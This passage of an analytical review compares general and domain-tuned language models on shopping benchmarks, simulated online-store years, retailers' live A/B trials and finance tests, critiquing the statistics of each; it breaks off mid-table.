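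The scores look like the percentage of the task's 176 questions answered exactly right. GLM-5.1's 1.1 would be two correct answers, and Llama 3.3 70B's 5.1 would be nine. Such scores could come from questions with several correct options, where a model gets credit only for naming all of them and no others. With five options there are 31 possible answers, so a guesser would score about 3.2. If that was the format, the models did no better than chance, but a model that judged four of the five options correctly on every question would also have scored zero. Until JD publishes the format, the result is weak evidence about how well general models understand customers. Leaving out both purchase tasks would raise Gemini 3 Pro's total from 69.1 to about 74.

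### Advice in conversation

Customers often don't know exactly what they want at the start, and short questions with fixed answers can't test how well a model helps them find out. Fan, Min and colleagues (2026), four of whom had also worked on Shopping MMLU, graded whole conversations in *Shopping Reasoning Bench*. The test has 525 shopping missions, 293 of them with several turns. Retail experts wrote 10,863 criteria for judging the replies, about 21 per mission, such as whether a reply weighs one product's advantages against another's or checks that two products work together. Each criterion is either met or not, and the more important ones count for more.

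Nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families had pass rates between 57% and 77%, a wide enough range that the choice of model matters. In the missions with several turns, every model scored 13 to 29 points lower on the optional criteria, which reward advice beyond the minimum, than on the required ones. Scores also fell by 4 to 18 points as conversations went on. Rankings based on single questions don't measure this decline, so a shop whose customers talk to its assistant at length needs to measure it.

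Shopee's *EComAgentBench* found a related weakness. Models met fewer of a customer's hidden requirements than of the visible ones. Its 662 tasks split these requirements among the request, a stored profile and answers that the customer gives only if the model asks. The model can make up to 100 tool calls before it has to choose one product. The best of seven models chose correctly in 57.1% of the tasks.

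*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November on 169 difficult requests from real commercial conversations. It kept the date of each message because a need can expire. In one case, a gift deadline has already passed, there is a limit of one bag, and the customer hasn't mentioned the hospital's list of what to bring or how the baby will be fed. A good reply drops the old deadline and leaves the unknowns open instead of guessing.

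The researchers gave every model the same product records and written principles for a good reply, then graded its replies on 1,328 criteria that it couldn't see. Core criteria cover what a reply must do, such as respecting the budget and making only claims that the product records support. Excellence criteria reward useful comparisons and advice on what to buy first. Safety criteria cover risks specific to the case. The scores are averages over three runs.

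| Model | Core | Excellence | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.9% | 29.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.4% | 37.2% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.0% | 36.3% | 95.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.3% | 37.2% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 39.8% | 91.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 88.8% | 26.4% | 82.2% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 87.0% | 32.9% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 80.3% | 18.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 71.3% | 25.4% | 71.1% |
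| Qwen3.5-35B | 68.9% | 21.1% | 60.0% |

On the core criteria, the three Qwen3.5 models rank by size and the newer Qwen3.8-Max is far ahead of all three, as rank transfer predicts. The order changes on excellence, where GPT-6.1 Sol falls from first to sixth and Claude Opus 5 rises from fifth to first. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is about 0.66 over all ten models but about 0.12 among the seven newest, a familiar effect of range restriction. The safety percentages are all consistent with only 15 criteria, in which case one failure lowers a score by nearly 7 points and most of the differences in that column mean little.

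A core score of 95.9% can still leave many replies with at least one failure, because a single reply has to pass several checks. If a reply faced five core criteria and passed each independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all five only 81% of the time. Most of the failures concerned evidence. Product claims that the supplied records didn't support made up 30.8% of failures, and unjustified assurances that a product would suit the customer made up another 22.1%. When the shopper switched to a different purchase mid-conversation, 24.5% of replies mixed up whose needs or which requirements applied. These are errors of careless reading and reasoning, which better general training might reduce without any shopping data.

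DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the replies first, including its own. One expert then reviewed the labels and disagreed with 41 of 13,280. Dai and colleagues report no scores for human shop assistants, so it isn't clear whether 40% on excellence is poor or just reflects a strict list of extras. The 169 replies cost $15.19 from Claude Opus 5, about 9 cents each, and $0.79 from MiMo-V2.6-Pro, about half a cent each.

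GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are the newest models from their developers in any of these tests. None of the tests includes the strongest public models of December 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4). Newer models have mostly done better on core requirements, so the 95.9% may already be out of date.

None of the three conversation tests measures what happens when an assistant can change a customer's account. According to *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains*, existing tests focus on finding products and leave out tasks such as managing an account or a gift card. They also tend to check only whether the model completed the request, so an assistant could pass even if it bought the wrong item along the way or deleted a saved address.

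### Running online stores for a simulated year

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models as sellers on a simulated Chinese marketplace. Each model starts with ¥100,000 and has 365 simulated days to make as much money as it can. It can run up to four stores at once, choosing from 6,886 products and 576 suppliers based on data from Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall. It acts through 18 tools, most of which use up simulated minutes from a ten-hour working day. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, for example, and messaging suppliers takes 30. Once the transcript reaches 120,000 tokens, the software deletes the oldest parts, so the model has to save whatever it will need later in up to 20 notes.

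A fixed formula decides how much customers buy. The software starts from the usual sales in a category and multiplies them by factors for price, weekends, promotions, season, special events and the store's reputation. It then allows for saturation with

sales = d × κ / (κ + D)

where d is the demand for one product, D the combined demand for all the store's products in that category, and κ the category's capacity. A second cut of the same form applies to the whole store. In one example, the two cuts reduced an expected 128 sales of an accessory to 9. Filling a store with near-identical products therefore gains the model almost nothing.

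The platform also holds the model's revenue for nine days after shipping, while the model pays suppliers at once. One order of 40 units cost ¥2,447 and brought in its first cash on day 16. A run ends in bankruptcy after ten mornings in a row with a negative bank balance. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before receiving any revenue.

The model has to haggle over everything it buys, and 152 of the suppliers are fraudulent. Some overcharge, while others deliver too little or send defective goods. A program with fixed rules sets every price and decides whether the supplier accepts, and a language model only puts the decision into words. A persuasive model therefore can't talk a supplier below its minimum price. The bargaining score is

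(v − p) / (v − c)

where v is the market price, p the agreed price and c the supplier's hidden minimum. One supplier opened at ¥149.81 for a product with a market price of ¥199.75 and a minimum of ¥101.27. Accepting at once would score 49.94 / 98.48 ≈ 0.51. Claude Opus 4.7's average score of 0.811 corresponds to getting the product for about ¥120.

Each model played the year five times. The table shows 12 of the 18.

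| Model | Final assets, ¥ thousand | Standard deviation | Bargaining score | Spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 314 | 0.672 | 18.5% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805 | 188 | 0.772 | 3.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 689 | 0.700 | 16.6% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 231 | 0.662 | 5.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 111 | 0.713 | 6.1% | 0 |
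| GLM 5.2 (high) | 301 | 124 | 0.693 | 2.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 111 | 0.811 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 266 | 0.649 | 15.0% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 190 | 79 | 0.777 | 2.1% | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 165 | 134 | 0.616 | 9.9% | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 14 | 0.596 | 17.2% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1 | 11 | 0.625 | 20.1% | 4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its stake by 14 but came 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best bargainer and lost almost nothing to fraud, yet came eighth in final assets. Across all 18 models, final assets have a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with bargaining and 0.41 with avoiding fraud, though the second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7.

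Fraud did so little damage to the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because overcharging suppliers in the simulation still ask prices that an honest supplier might ask, and suppliers that deliver short still send most of the goods. GPT-5.6 Sol also did far more business, with 3,668 tool calls a year against 1,023 for Claude Opus 4.7. It ordered from 31.7% of the fraudulent suppliers it approached, compared with 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. A real retailer might prefer Claude Opus 4.7, the more careful model, since GPT-5.6 Sol also had the largest refund bill, ¥1.62 million, and the score counts disappointed customers only through lost sales and refunds.

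Newer models did better on this benchmark without any known training for the task. The Qwen models' average assets rose over four successive releases, from ¥1,000 to ¥47,000, then ¥165,000, then ¥416,000. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 tied, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did much better. Alibaba's Qwen team built the benchmark, so the Qwen figures deserve some caution, though an American model came first.

Few models learned from their own experience during the year. When a model bought the same product from the same honest supplier again, it could have started from the lowest price it had already won. In 16 of the 18 cases, models overpaid by more on these repeat orders than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview clearly did better than it would have with its prices in random order. Models used only 0.66% of their tool calls to change prices and 2.1% for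 their notes.

### What five runs can settle

With five runs and a standard deviation of s, the 95% margin around an average is

2.78 × s / √5 ≈ 1.24s

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gives a range from about ¥1,041,000 to ¥1,821,000, just above Fable 5's range of ¥572,000 to ¥1,038,000, so its first place is fairly safe. GPT-5.5's range runs from below zero to more than ¥1.5 million, so its third place is not secure. The sixth model, GLM 5.2, and the thirteenth, Qwen3.7-Max, differ by ¥136,000, which is too little to distinguish from chance with five runs. Qwen3.7-Max ended one year with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790.

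The fraud ranking is even less stable. For 15 of the 18 models, the share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers had a standard deviation across runs larger than its average. A few large orders could move GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked sixteenth, by several places.

All five runs also used the same simulated year, with the same suppliers, promotions and disasters. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the margins only cover variation in the models' own choices and in the wording of the suppliers' messages. Another year might favour a different model, and more runs of the same year would not show whether it does.

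A shop planning to use one of these models would also want to know how badly the model does in its worst years. GPT-5.5 earned far more on average than Claude Opus 4.7 but went bankrupt in two of its five one-year runs. Five runs without a bankruptcy wouldn't prove a model safe, since a model with a 30% chance of bankruptcy in each run would survive all five about 17% of the time.

### Against people and a simple program

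*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in a simulation similar to *E-Commerce Bench*, which has no human players. The seller starts with ¥2,000 in cash and a ¥1,000 deposit, can list up to 50 products and buys each one from a supplier only when a customer orders it. The catalogue has 98,843 products from 1688, Alibaba's wholesale site, with a year of real demand for each. The two baselines were three people with no experience of running an online shop and a simple program that checked the store daily, removed products that weren't selling or had supply problems, and filled the gaps from the daily market report.

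Eight models played three times in each of two agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. ReAct is a minimal loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. Hermes adds memory, planning and the ability to write and run code. The table gives average final assets in thousands of yuan.

| Seller | With ReAct | With Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 52.9 |
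| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 35.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 42.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.7 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.5 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Simple program | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Three people | 217.6 | 217.6 |

The program and the people used neither framework, so their figures are the same in both columns. The best combination made 27.3% of what the novices made. Ten of the 16 combinations beat the simple program, three of them by less than ¥1,300. Three novices are a small sample, but a gap of nearly four to one is too large to explain by their being unusually gifted.

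Changing the framework changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.7-Max came sixth with ReAct and first with Hermes, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.52. Its first place is uncertain, because its results with Hermes varied by 55% of their average across three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest average over both frameworks and also came first in *E-Commerce Bench*. A business choosing a model for this kind of work would have to test it with the software it plans to use.

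Many of the failures had little to do with knowledge of retail. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the store couldn't recover, then did nothing in 355 of the 523 remaining sessions. Qwen3.7-Max once misremembered the end date and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days to go. Claude Opus 4.8 cut its store from 47 products to three because it assumed that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, but demand for each listing in the simulation is independent.

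GPT-5.6 Sol made 7,257 tool calls with ReAct, nearly as many as the people's 8,311, but earned less than a fifth as much. As the year went on, the people moved to more expensive products once they had the cash, went back to cheaper ones when the results disappointed, and followed seasonal demand more closely than any of the models. Shi and colleagues did not train a model on records of good shopkeeping, so their study can't show whether domain training would teach these habits or whether they will come with better general models.

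## What online retailers have built and measured

Retailers can test models on real customers as well as in simulated stores. In an A/B test, software assigns each visitor at random to the current system or a new one, and the company compares what the two groups buy. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the system. Nearly all published trials compare a new system with older software or with no assistant, and very few compare a tuned model with a general one.

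### Which models do the work

General models are most visible in shopping assistants. According to *Ecommerce Trends* (2026), a trade-press article from Digital Commerce 360, the American department store Macy's runs its "Ask Macy's" assistant on Google's technology, and Google also works with Walmart and Home Depot. The article doesn't say whether anyone has tuned the models for these shops. An assistant that only calls a service such as ChatGPT lacks information about a shop's promotion rules and stock, and *SIA* warns that it is therefore prone to inventing product facts.

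According to *SIA*, live search usually leaves time only for small models, which developers train to imitate a larger one (distillation). JD.com's AI Search, described in *CogSearch* (2026), uses versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general model. It still takes 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.8 for JD's ordinary search. *Enhancement of E-commerce Sponsored Search Relevancy with LLM* (2026) recommends a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 over two versions of the older encoder BERT for Walmart's search advertisements. eBay and Shopee have trained larger models of their own, e-Llama and Compass-v3.

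A large model can also work entirely in the background. In *A Case-Driven Multi-Agent Framework for E-Commerce Search Relevance* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with continued pretraining on shopping data extracts the brand and attributes mentioned in each recent search for the live search engine to use. In *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026), a language model labels search results in advance, and a much faster ranking model trains on those labels.

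| Kind of model | Retailer | Job | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, with instructions | Macy's | Shopping assistant | Google's technology, tuning not stated |
| General, with instructions | Amazon | Judging search results | A language model with written rules |
| General, with instructions | JD.com | Checking new catalogue terms | Several general models that vote |
| Tuned | JD.com | AI Search | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion parameters |
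| Tuned | JD.com | Filling in product details | An 8-billion-parameter model |
| Tuned | Walmart | Matching advertisements to searches | LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters |
| Tuned | Shopify | Search and recommendations | LFM2, 2.6 billion parameters |

A company can appear under both kinds, as JD.com does. A retailer may pick a small tuned model because it is fast and cheap, keeps customer records in-house, and doesn't change when an outside supplier updates its service, so the choice is weak evidence about which model is most accurate.

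### Shopify's trade of quality for speed

Shopify's software runs the online stores of millions of merchants. Its paper *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a search by writing product codes instead of sentences. The model reads a query or a customer's past purchases and predicts the codes of suitable products. Each code has three parts, each with 8,192 possible values. Shopify computes the codes from product descriptions, so similar products share the beginning of their codes.

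Its domain training covered about 105 billion tokens of product data, search sessions and purchase histories. Kangaspunta and colleagues gave four general models this kind of training. The middle column gives the time within which 95% of requests finished.

| Starting model | Time for 95% of requests | Average quality compared with LFM2-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 30 ms | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73 ms | +1.0% |
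| Qwen3-4B | 105 ms | +3.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 143 ms | +4.9% |

Shopify deployed LFM2-2.6B, the least accurate of the four models and by far the fastest. Before the training, Qwen3-14B scored 80% on the general test MMLU and LFM2-2.6B scored 65%. Qwen3-14B's 15-point lead shrank to a 4.9% advantage in search and recommendations. The training recipes differed somewhat between the models, so the comparison is approximate.

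In shorter trial runs, domain training cut LFM2-2.6B's MMLU score from 65% to 25% and Qwen3-14B's from 80% to 25%, no better than random guessing. Making general text, mathematics and code a tenth of the training material raised the scores only to 32% and 39%, respectively. This didn't improve search or recommendations in the larger model and made the smaller one slightly worse at both. A retailer that wants a conversational assistant can't accept such a loss of general knowledge, but a model that only writes product codes doesn't need that knowledge. For such a model, a general benchmark score after domain training doesn't show how well it does its job.

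### JD.com's Oxygen AI Item Center

JD.com sells tens of billions of product variants, and merchants often describe them incompletely. The company's AI Item Center, described in *JD Oxygen AI Item Center (Oxygen AIIC) V1*, adds the missing details. For example, given the title "summer ice-silk sun-protective cardigan", it records ice silk as the material, summer as the season and sun protection as the function.

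The system first builds a dictionary of product attributes. A tuned 8-billion-parameter model found about 4.5 million possible attribute values in listings, searches and web pages. A tuned encoder then grouped the synonyms, leaving 2.1 million. To describe a product, the encoder looks up the ten dictionary entries closest to it for each attribute, and another tuned model picks the ones that apply. Because the dictionary is separate from the models, JD can add a new term without retraining them.

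The domain-trained encoder's similarity scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with JD's reference ratings, compared with 0.62 for a general encoder. For the final step, JD reports that general models with hundreds of billions of parameters usually stay below 80% precision, while the latest complete system reaches 94.2% precision and 82.8% recall. JD doesn't name the general models or say how it prompted them, so the comparison is only rough.

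JD found that different base models performed within 2% of each other after fine-tuning. Like Shopify's figures, this suggests that domain training removes much of the difference between general models, at least on narrow tasks with plenty of examples.

JD still uses general models to check proposed dictionary entries, because tuned models handle concepts outside their training data poorly. Several general models vote on each entry and would reject, for example, a "spicy-flavoured computer". Very large general models also generated the examples used to train the small model to find new terms.

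According to JD, the system now fills in more than 80% of core attributes automatically when a merchant lists a product. The share of search results with faulty product information fell by 37%, and improved product pictures and text raised click-through by about 9%. These gains come from the whole system, and none of them compares the tuned models with general ones.

### Live trials against older systems

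The largest published set of retail trials predates today's models. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers seven randomised experiments that a cross-border shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. One author worked for the platform and two consulted for it. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. Better handling of search queries and automatically written product descriptions raised sales by about 2 to 3%, and the advertising uses had no detectable effect.

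Part of the chatbot's advantage came from comparing it with no live help before buying, whereas the new search system replaced one that already worked reasonably well. Gains from trials with different controls therefore can't be used to rank the models. The table shows four trials and what each system replaced.

| Trial | New system | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border platform, 2023–24 | Chatbot for questions before a purchase | No live help | Sales +16.3% |
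| JD.com, two weeks, 10% of traffic | AI Search with tuned Qwen3 models | Ordinary search | Conversion +0.41% |
| *CSRM-LLM* (2025), half of users | Small model distilled from a tuned language model | Previous search model | Sessions with a purchase +0.866% |
| Shopify home feed, length not given | Existing recommendations plus the tuned model | Existing recommendations | Orders +7.95%, conversion +9.85% |

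At JD, conversion (the share of visitors who buy) rose by only 0.41% on average, but by more than 30% for gift ideas, comparisons and questions about technical products. If the entire average gain came from those searches, they would account for at most about 1.4% of conversions. Customers in the new group could choose whether to use AI Search, so the average includes many who never tried it. *CogSearch* also reports a 5% fall in the effort customers needed to decide.

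Shopify also ran several A/B tests of its model in search. Kangaspunta and colleagues say the results supported deploying it but give no figures. In an offline test, removing the model from the search system lowered the relevance score by 6.5%, and using the model alone lowered it by 12.8%.

Other companies measure the quality of results instead of sales. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *LORE* that successive versions of Alibaba's tuned relevance model raised an online measure called GoodRate by 27% in total. *LEAPS* (2026) describes a month-long trial on Taobao's AI Search in July 2025 that measured clicks and how often a search returned at least ten relevant products. These measures respond faster than sales, but customers may see relevant products without buying any.

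None of these trials included a third group that used an untuned general model. They show that the new systems beat what the companies had before, but not that domain training was the reason. A prompted general model might have done as well, or better if it were fast enough.

Companies also seldom publish trials that failed, which inflates the published gains. Suppose many retailers each test a change that truly raises sales by 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. In 24% of the trials, the measured gain would exceed about 0.8%, the threshold for statistical significance. If companies published only those trials, the average published gain would be about 1.0%, twice the true one. The bias matters most for gains below 1%, such as the two search results in the table, unless the trials were large enough to make the standard error very small.

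### A tuned model against GPT-5.2

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared a general model with Javo, a sales assistant made by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The trial ran from 1 May to 30 September 2026 and covered 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites. Visitors saw no assistant, an assistant based on GPT-5.2, or Javo, and 20 of the sites also had a group served by human staff. Both AI assistants had the same chat window, product search, tools and basic instructions, but GPT-5.2 also received sales advice written by a professional trainer.

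Among visitors who wrote to an assistant, those in Javo's group were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a sales lead than those in the other group (95% interval 16.9% to 26.3%). The models couldn't influence who joined the conversation, because visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything. About 8% of visitors in each group did so.

Taken at face value, this is the strongest live evidence for domain training in retail. But Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the paper reports no independent statistical review or registration. Several of its figures are also hard to reconcile. For example, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no assistant and by 16.9% compared with GPT-5.2. These figures imply that the GPT-5.2 assistant cut revenue per visitor by about 6% compared with no assistant (1.100 / 1.169 ≈ 0.94), a loss the paper doesn't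 report.

The 16.9% is also hard to explain for another reason. The two assistants looked identical until a visitor wrote, so any difference in revenue should come from the 8% who did. Tannenbaum had assumed in planning that 2.2% of all visitors and 8% of those who chatted would buy. The chatters would then make 0.08 × 0.08 / 0.022 ≈ 29% of purchases, and a 21.6% improvement among them would raise the total by about 6%. To reach 16.9%, they would also have to spend far more per order. Tannenbaum had expected between 1% and 4%.

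The paper also has smaller problems. The plan sets a 10% margin for judging Javo no worse than human staff, but the results use 7%. The revenue measure subtracts refunds made up to 30 days after the trial, but the paper appeared before that period ended.

Even without these problems, the live trial would not isolate the effect of the training, because Javo and GPT-5.2 started as different models. A simulated sales test gives a fairer comparison. Qwen3-32B scored 5.73 out of 10 before training and 7.01 afterwards, while the best general model scored 6.21. Training also raised Qwen's score on following a shop's policies from 65% to 73%, equal to the best general model. A version trained without examples of what a seller may not promise sold slightly better in the simulation but scored only 58% on policies.

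### Training Taobao's assistant with a tuned judge

Domain training can also improve an assistant indirectly, by improving the judge that grades its answers during reinforcement learning. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *E-GenRM*, built such a judge for Taobao's shopping agent from Qwen3.5-27B, using a month of customers' browsing and purchases. The judge picks which of two possible answers suits the customer better. They compared it with prompted general models on 373 decisions labelled by experts. A decision counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

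| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, best prompt | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, best prompt | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, best prompt | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after domain training | 82.6% |
| The same, able to look up products and reviews | 87.4% |

Training added 19 points to the same model's score, but the trained model leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by only eight decisions out of 373. The 87.4% figure can't be compared directly with the general models' scores, because Sun and colleagues gave none of those models the lookup tools. Gemini's score ranged from 55.5% to 80.4% depending on the prompt, a wider range than the gap between most of the models in the table.

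The tuned judge beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which had written its training examples, so it must have gained information from another source. That source was most likely the record of what customers eventually bought, which Sun and colleagues used to label the answers.

In an offline evaluation, the shopping agent scored 0.653 before training, 0.715 after training with a general Gemini judge that experts had calibrated, and 0.728 after training with the tuned judge. The general judge therefore produced more than four-fifths of the improvement achieved with the tuned judge. In a 14-day A/B test on Taobao, the agent trained with the tuned judge raised the rate of effective assistance by 1.39 percentage points and customer satisfaction by 2.33 points. Judging by the offline scores, a good general judge might have produced much of that gain.

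### Public rankings of search models

Many search engines rely on embedding models, which give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Developers often choose one from MTEB, a public leaderboard. Algolia, which sells search software to online shops, checked whether MTEB's ranking holds for retail by testing the models on its customers' private data, using the ranking metric NDCG.

Seven models that ranked highly on the private data ranked lower on MTEB's English search tests. Among them, one model each from Google, Jina AI and Algolia itself did not make MTEB's top 20. Algolia concludes that a shop can't choose a model from a public leaderboard alone and needs a test built from its own data.

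The leaderboard is still somewhat useful, since most of the leading models seem to have stayed near the top. Algolia also benefits from the conclusion. It ranked its own models, which it had tuned for shopping, and one came second on the private data. The relevance scores came from shoppers' past clicks and purchases, which favour products that the shops' existing search already showed them. Kangaspunta and colleagues note the same bias in Shopify's purchase data.

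Public shopping tests also gave misleading results. On five public English datasets, models from Google and OpenAI fell to around 30th place, although a Google model had ranked near the top on the private data. Algolia suspects that many open models were trained on those public datasets. If so, a shop can't rely on a public test just because it is about shopping. Rankings also changed with language. When Algolia limited the private data to English, one Snowflake model rose from 24th place to 5th.

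### Stronger and weaker models as bargainers

The retail trials rarely compare a stronger general model with a weaker one from the same family, but Anthropic did so with its own staff. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace in which Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell or buy. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting anyone. In the version that led to real exchanges, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

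Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Neither model had any special training for the task, so the test concerns only general capability.

Opus did better than Haiku on most measures. People it represented completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same one to the same buyer for $38. Items were 7 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but that difference could be due to chance.

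Instructions mattered less than the choice of model. Some employees asked their agent to bargain hard, but once Anthropic accounted for their higher initial asking prices, it found no significant effect on what they earned or paid.

The employees hardly noticed which model they had. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. The difference between the models showed up only in the prices, so a shop that judged its assistant by customer satisfaction alone could miss a difference like this.

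## Finance, law and medicine

Retail software depends heavily on private records of what customers click and buy, while finance, law and medicine rely more on published material such as company reports, statutes and medical research. These fields are therefore a useful check on whether the retail findings hold elsewhere. Most published studies in them compare different products, and only a few test the same model with and without domain training.

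### Finance

The financial data company Bloomberg made the best-known early case for specialised models. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg pretrained from scratch on 569 billion tokens of financial and general text. The model did better on financial tasks than general models of the time, such as the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Seven of the 17 tasks concerned sentiment, for example whether a news story is good or bad for a company. Bloomberg had no access to GPT-3 and could only reuse published GPT-3 results.

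Two months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared newer general models with BloombergGPT. GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, did better than BloombergGPT at judging sentiment and answering questions about company reports. Yet *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) credits BloombergGPT with having "proved that domain-specific models are more effective for financial tasks". Bloomberg's results support only the narrower claim that a model trained on a great deal of financial text beat the general models Bloomberg could test in early 2023. As with Shopee's Compass-v3, there is no otherwise identical model trained without the domain data to compare BloombergGPT with.

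Two newer finance models, DianJin-R1 and Fin-R1, allow a fairer comparison because both were built from the same general model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on finding errors in 973 Chinese financial documents, such as research reports, insurance contracts and bond prospectuses. GPT-4o inserted the errors, and five finance experts checked them. Some errors need only general knowledge to spot, such as the date 31 April. Others need financial knowledge, such as a company raising equity "through debt financing". The hardest need reasoning across the document, as when the text gives passenger growth as 10.9% and a table gives 5.7%. A model gets credit only if it quotes the faulty sentence and names the right type of error.

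In *FINCHAIN*, Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on financial calculations such as compound interest. A program fills each problem template with new numbers and works out every step, so a model can't have memorised the answers. A final answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the program's answer.

| Model | Finding errors in documents (F1) | Calculations with a correct final answer |
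|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, general | 9.9 | 65.4% |
| DianJin-R1-7B, tuned from it for finance | 15.8 | 37.7% |
| Fin-R1, tuned from it for finance | 3.2 | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, newer general model | 40.0 | 32.3% |
| Best general model in each study | 48.3 (GPT-4o) | 84.7% (GPT-4.1) |

Financial training helped in only one of the four comparisons with the original model. DianJin-R1 gained 6 points at finding errors but lost 28 on calculations, and Fin-R1 did worse on both. In Xie and colleagues' results, the untuned Qwen2.5 came closer to the strongest general models than any of the five finance models did, although they write in the abstract that domain-adapted models can substantially narrow that gap.

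The calculation test may be unfair to models that reason at length. It limited answers to 4,096 tokens and required a program to recognise each numbered step. Qwen3-8B, which writes long reasoning by default, scored half as much as its predecessor, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.0% of the final answers right. DianJin-R1 and Fin-R1 were also trained in reasoning, so the limit may have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to finance.

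He and colleagues conclude that the base model largely sets the upper limit of what domain fine-tuning can achieve, citing the gap between DianJin-R1 at 15.8 and Qwen3-8B at 40.0. That gap reflects both a newer model and a different way of answering, since Qwen3-8B scored only 17.4 without written reasoning. Two finance models built from the same base, neither trained to find errors, also can't show where that limit lies.

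Another result in the same study is hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling. After He and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 8,700 passages with errors and 9,500 without, its F1 rose from 43.2 to 53.9, ahead of GPT-4o. The training and test passages came from the same process, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4o's invented errors look like. Its scores on five other financial tests rose or fell by about 2 points at most. The shopping-tuned models also made large gains on the tasks they had trained on and small ones elsewhere.

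None of these models is good enough to check documents alone. GPT-4o caught 67% of the errors, but only 38% of its reports were correct, so a bank's staff would spend much of their time dismissing false alarms. Two second-year finance students who checked 100 of the documents reached an F1 of 63.6, and more than 80% of their reports were correct. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored 53.4 on an English version with 56 documents. Later models may well have passed the students.

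#### What fine-tuning changed in BizCompass

In *BizCompass*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge separately from its use. About 6,400 of their 14,855 questions cover knowledge from academic journals in finance, economics, statistics and operations management, and the rest imitate the work of analysts, traders and consultants. To see what domain training adds, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each of two public sets of financial instructions and tested it on finance questions. The first two rows of the table show accuracy in per cent, and the last two show grades, apparently out of 5.

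| Type of question | Llama3-8B | Trained on about 177,000 examples | Trained on about 500,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | 38.9 | 51.2 | 38.0 |
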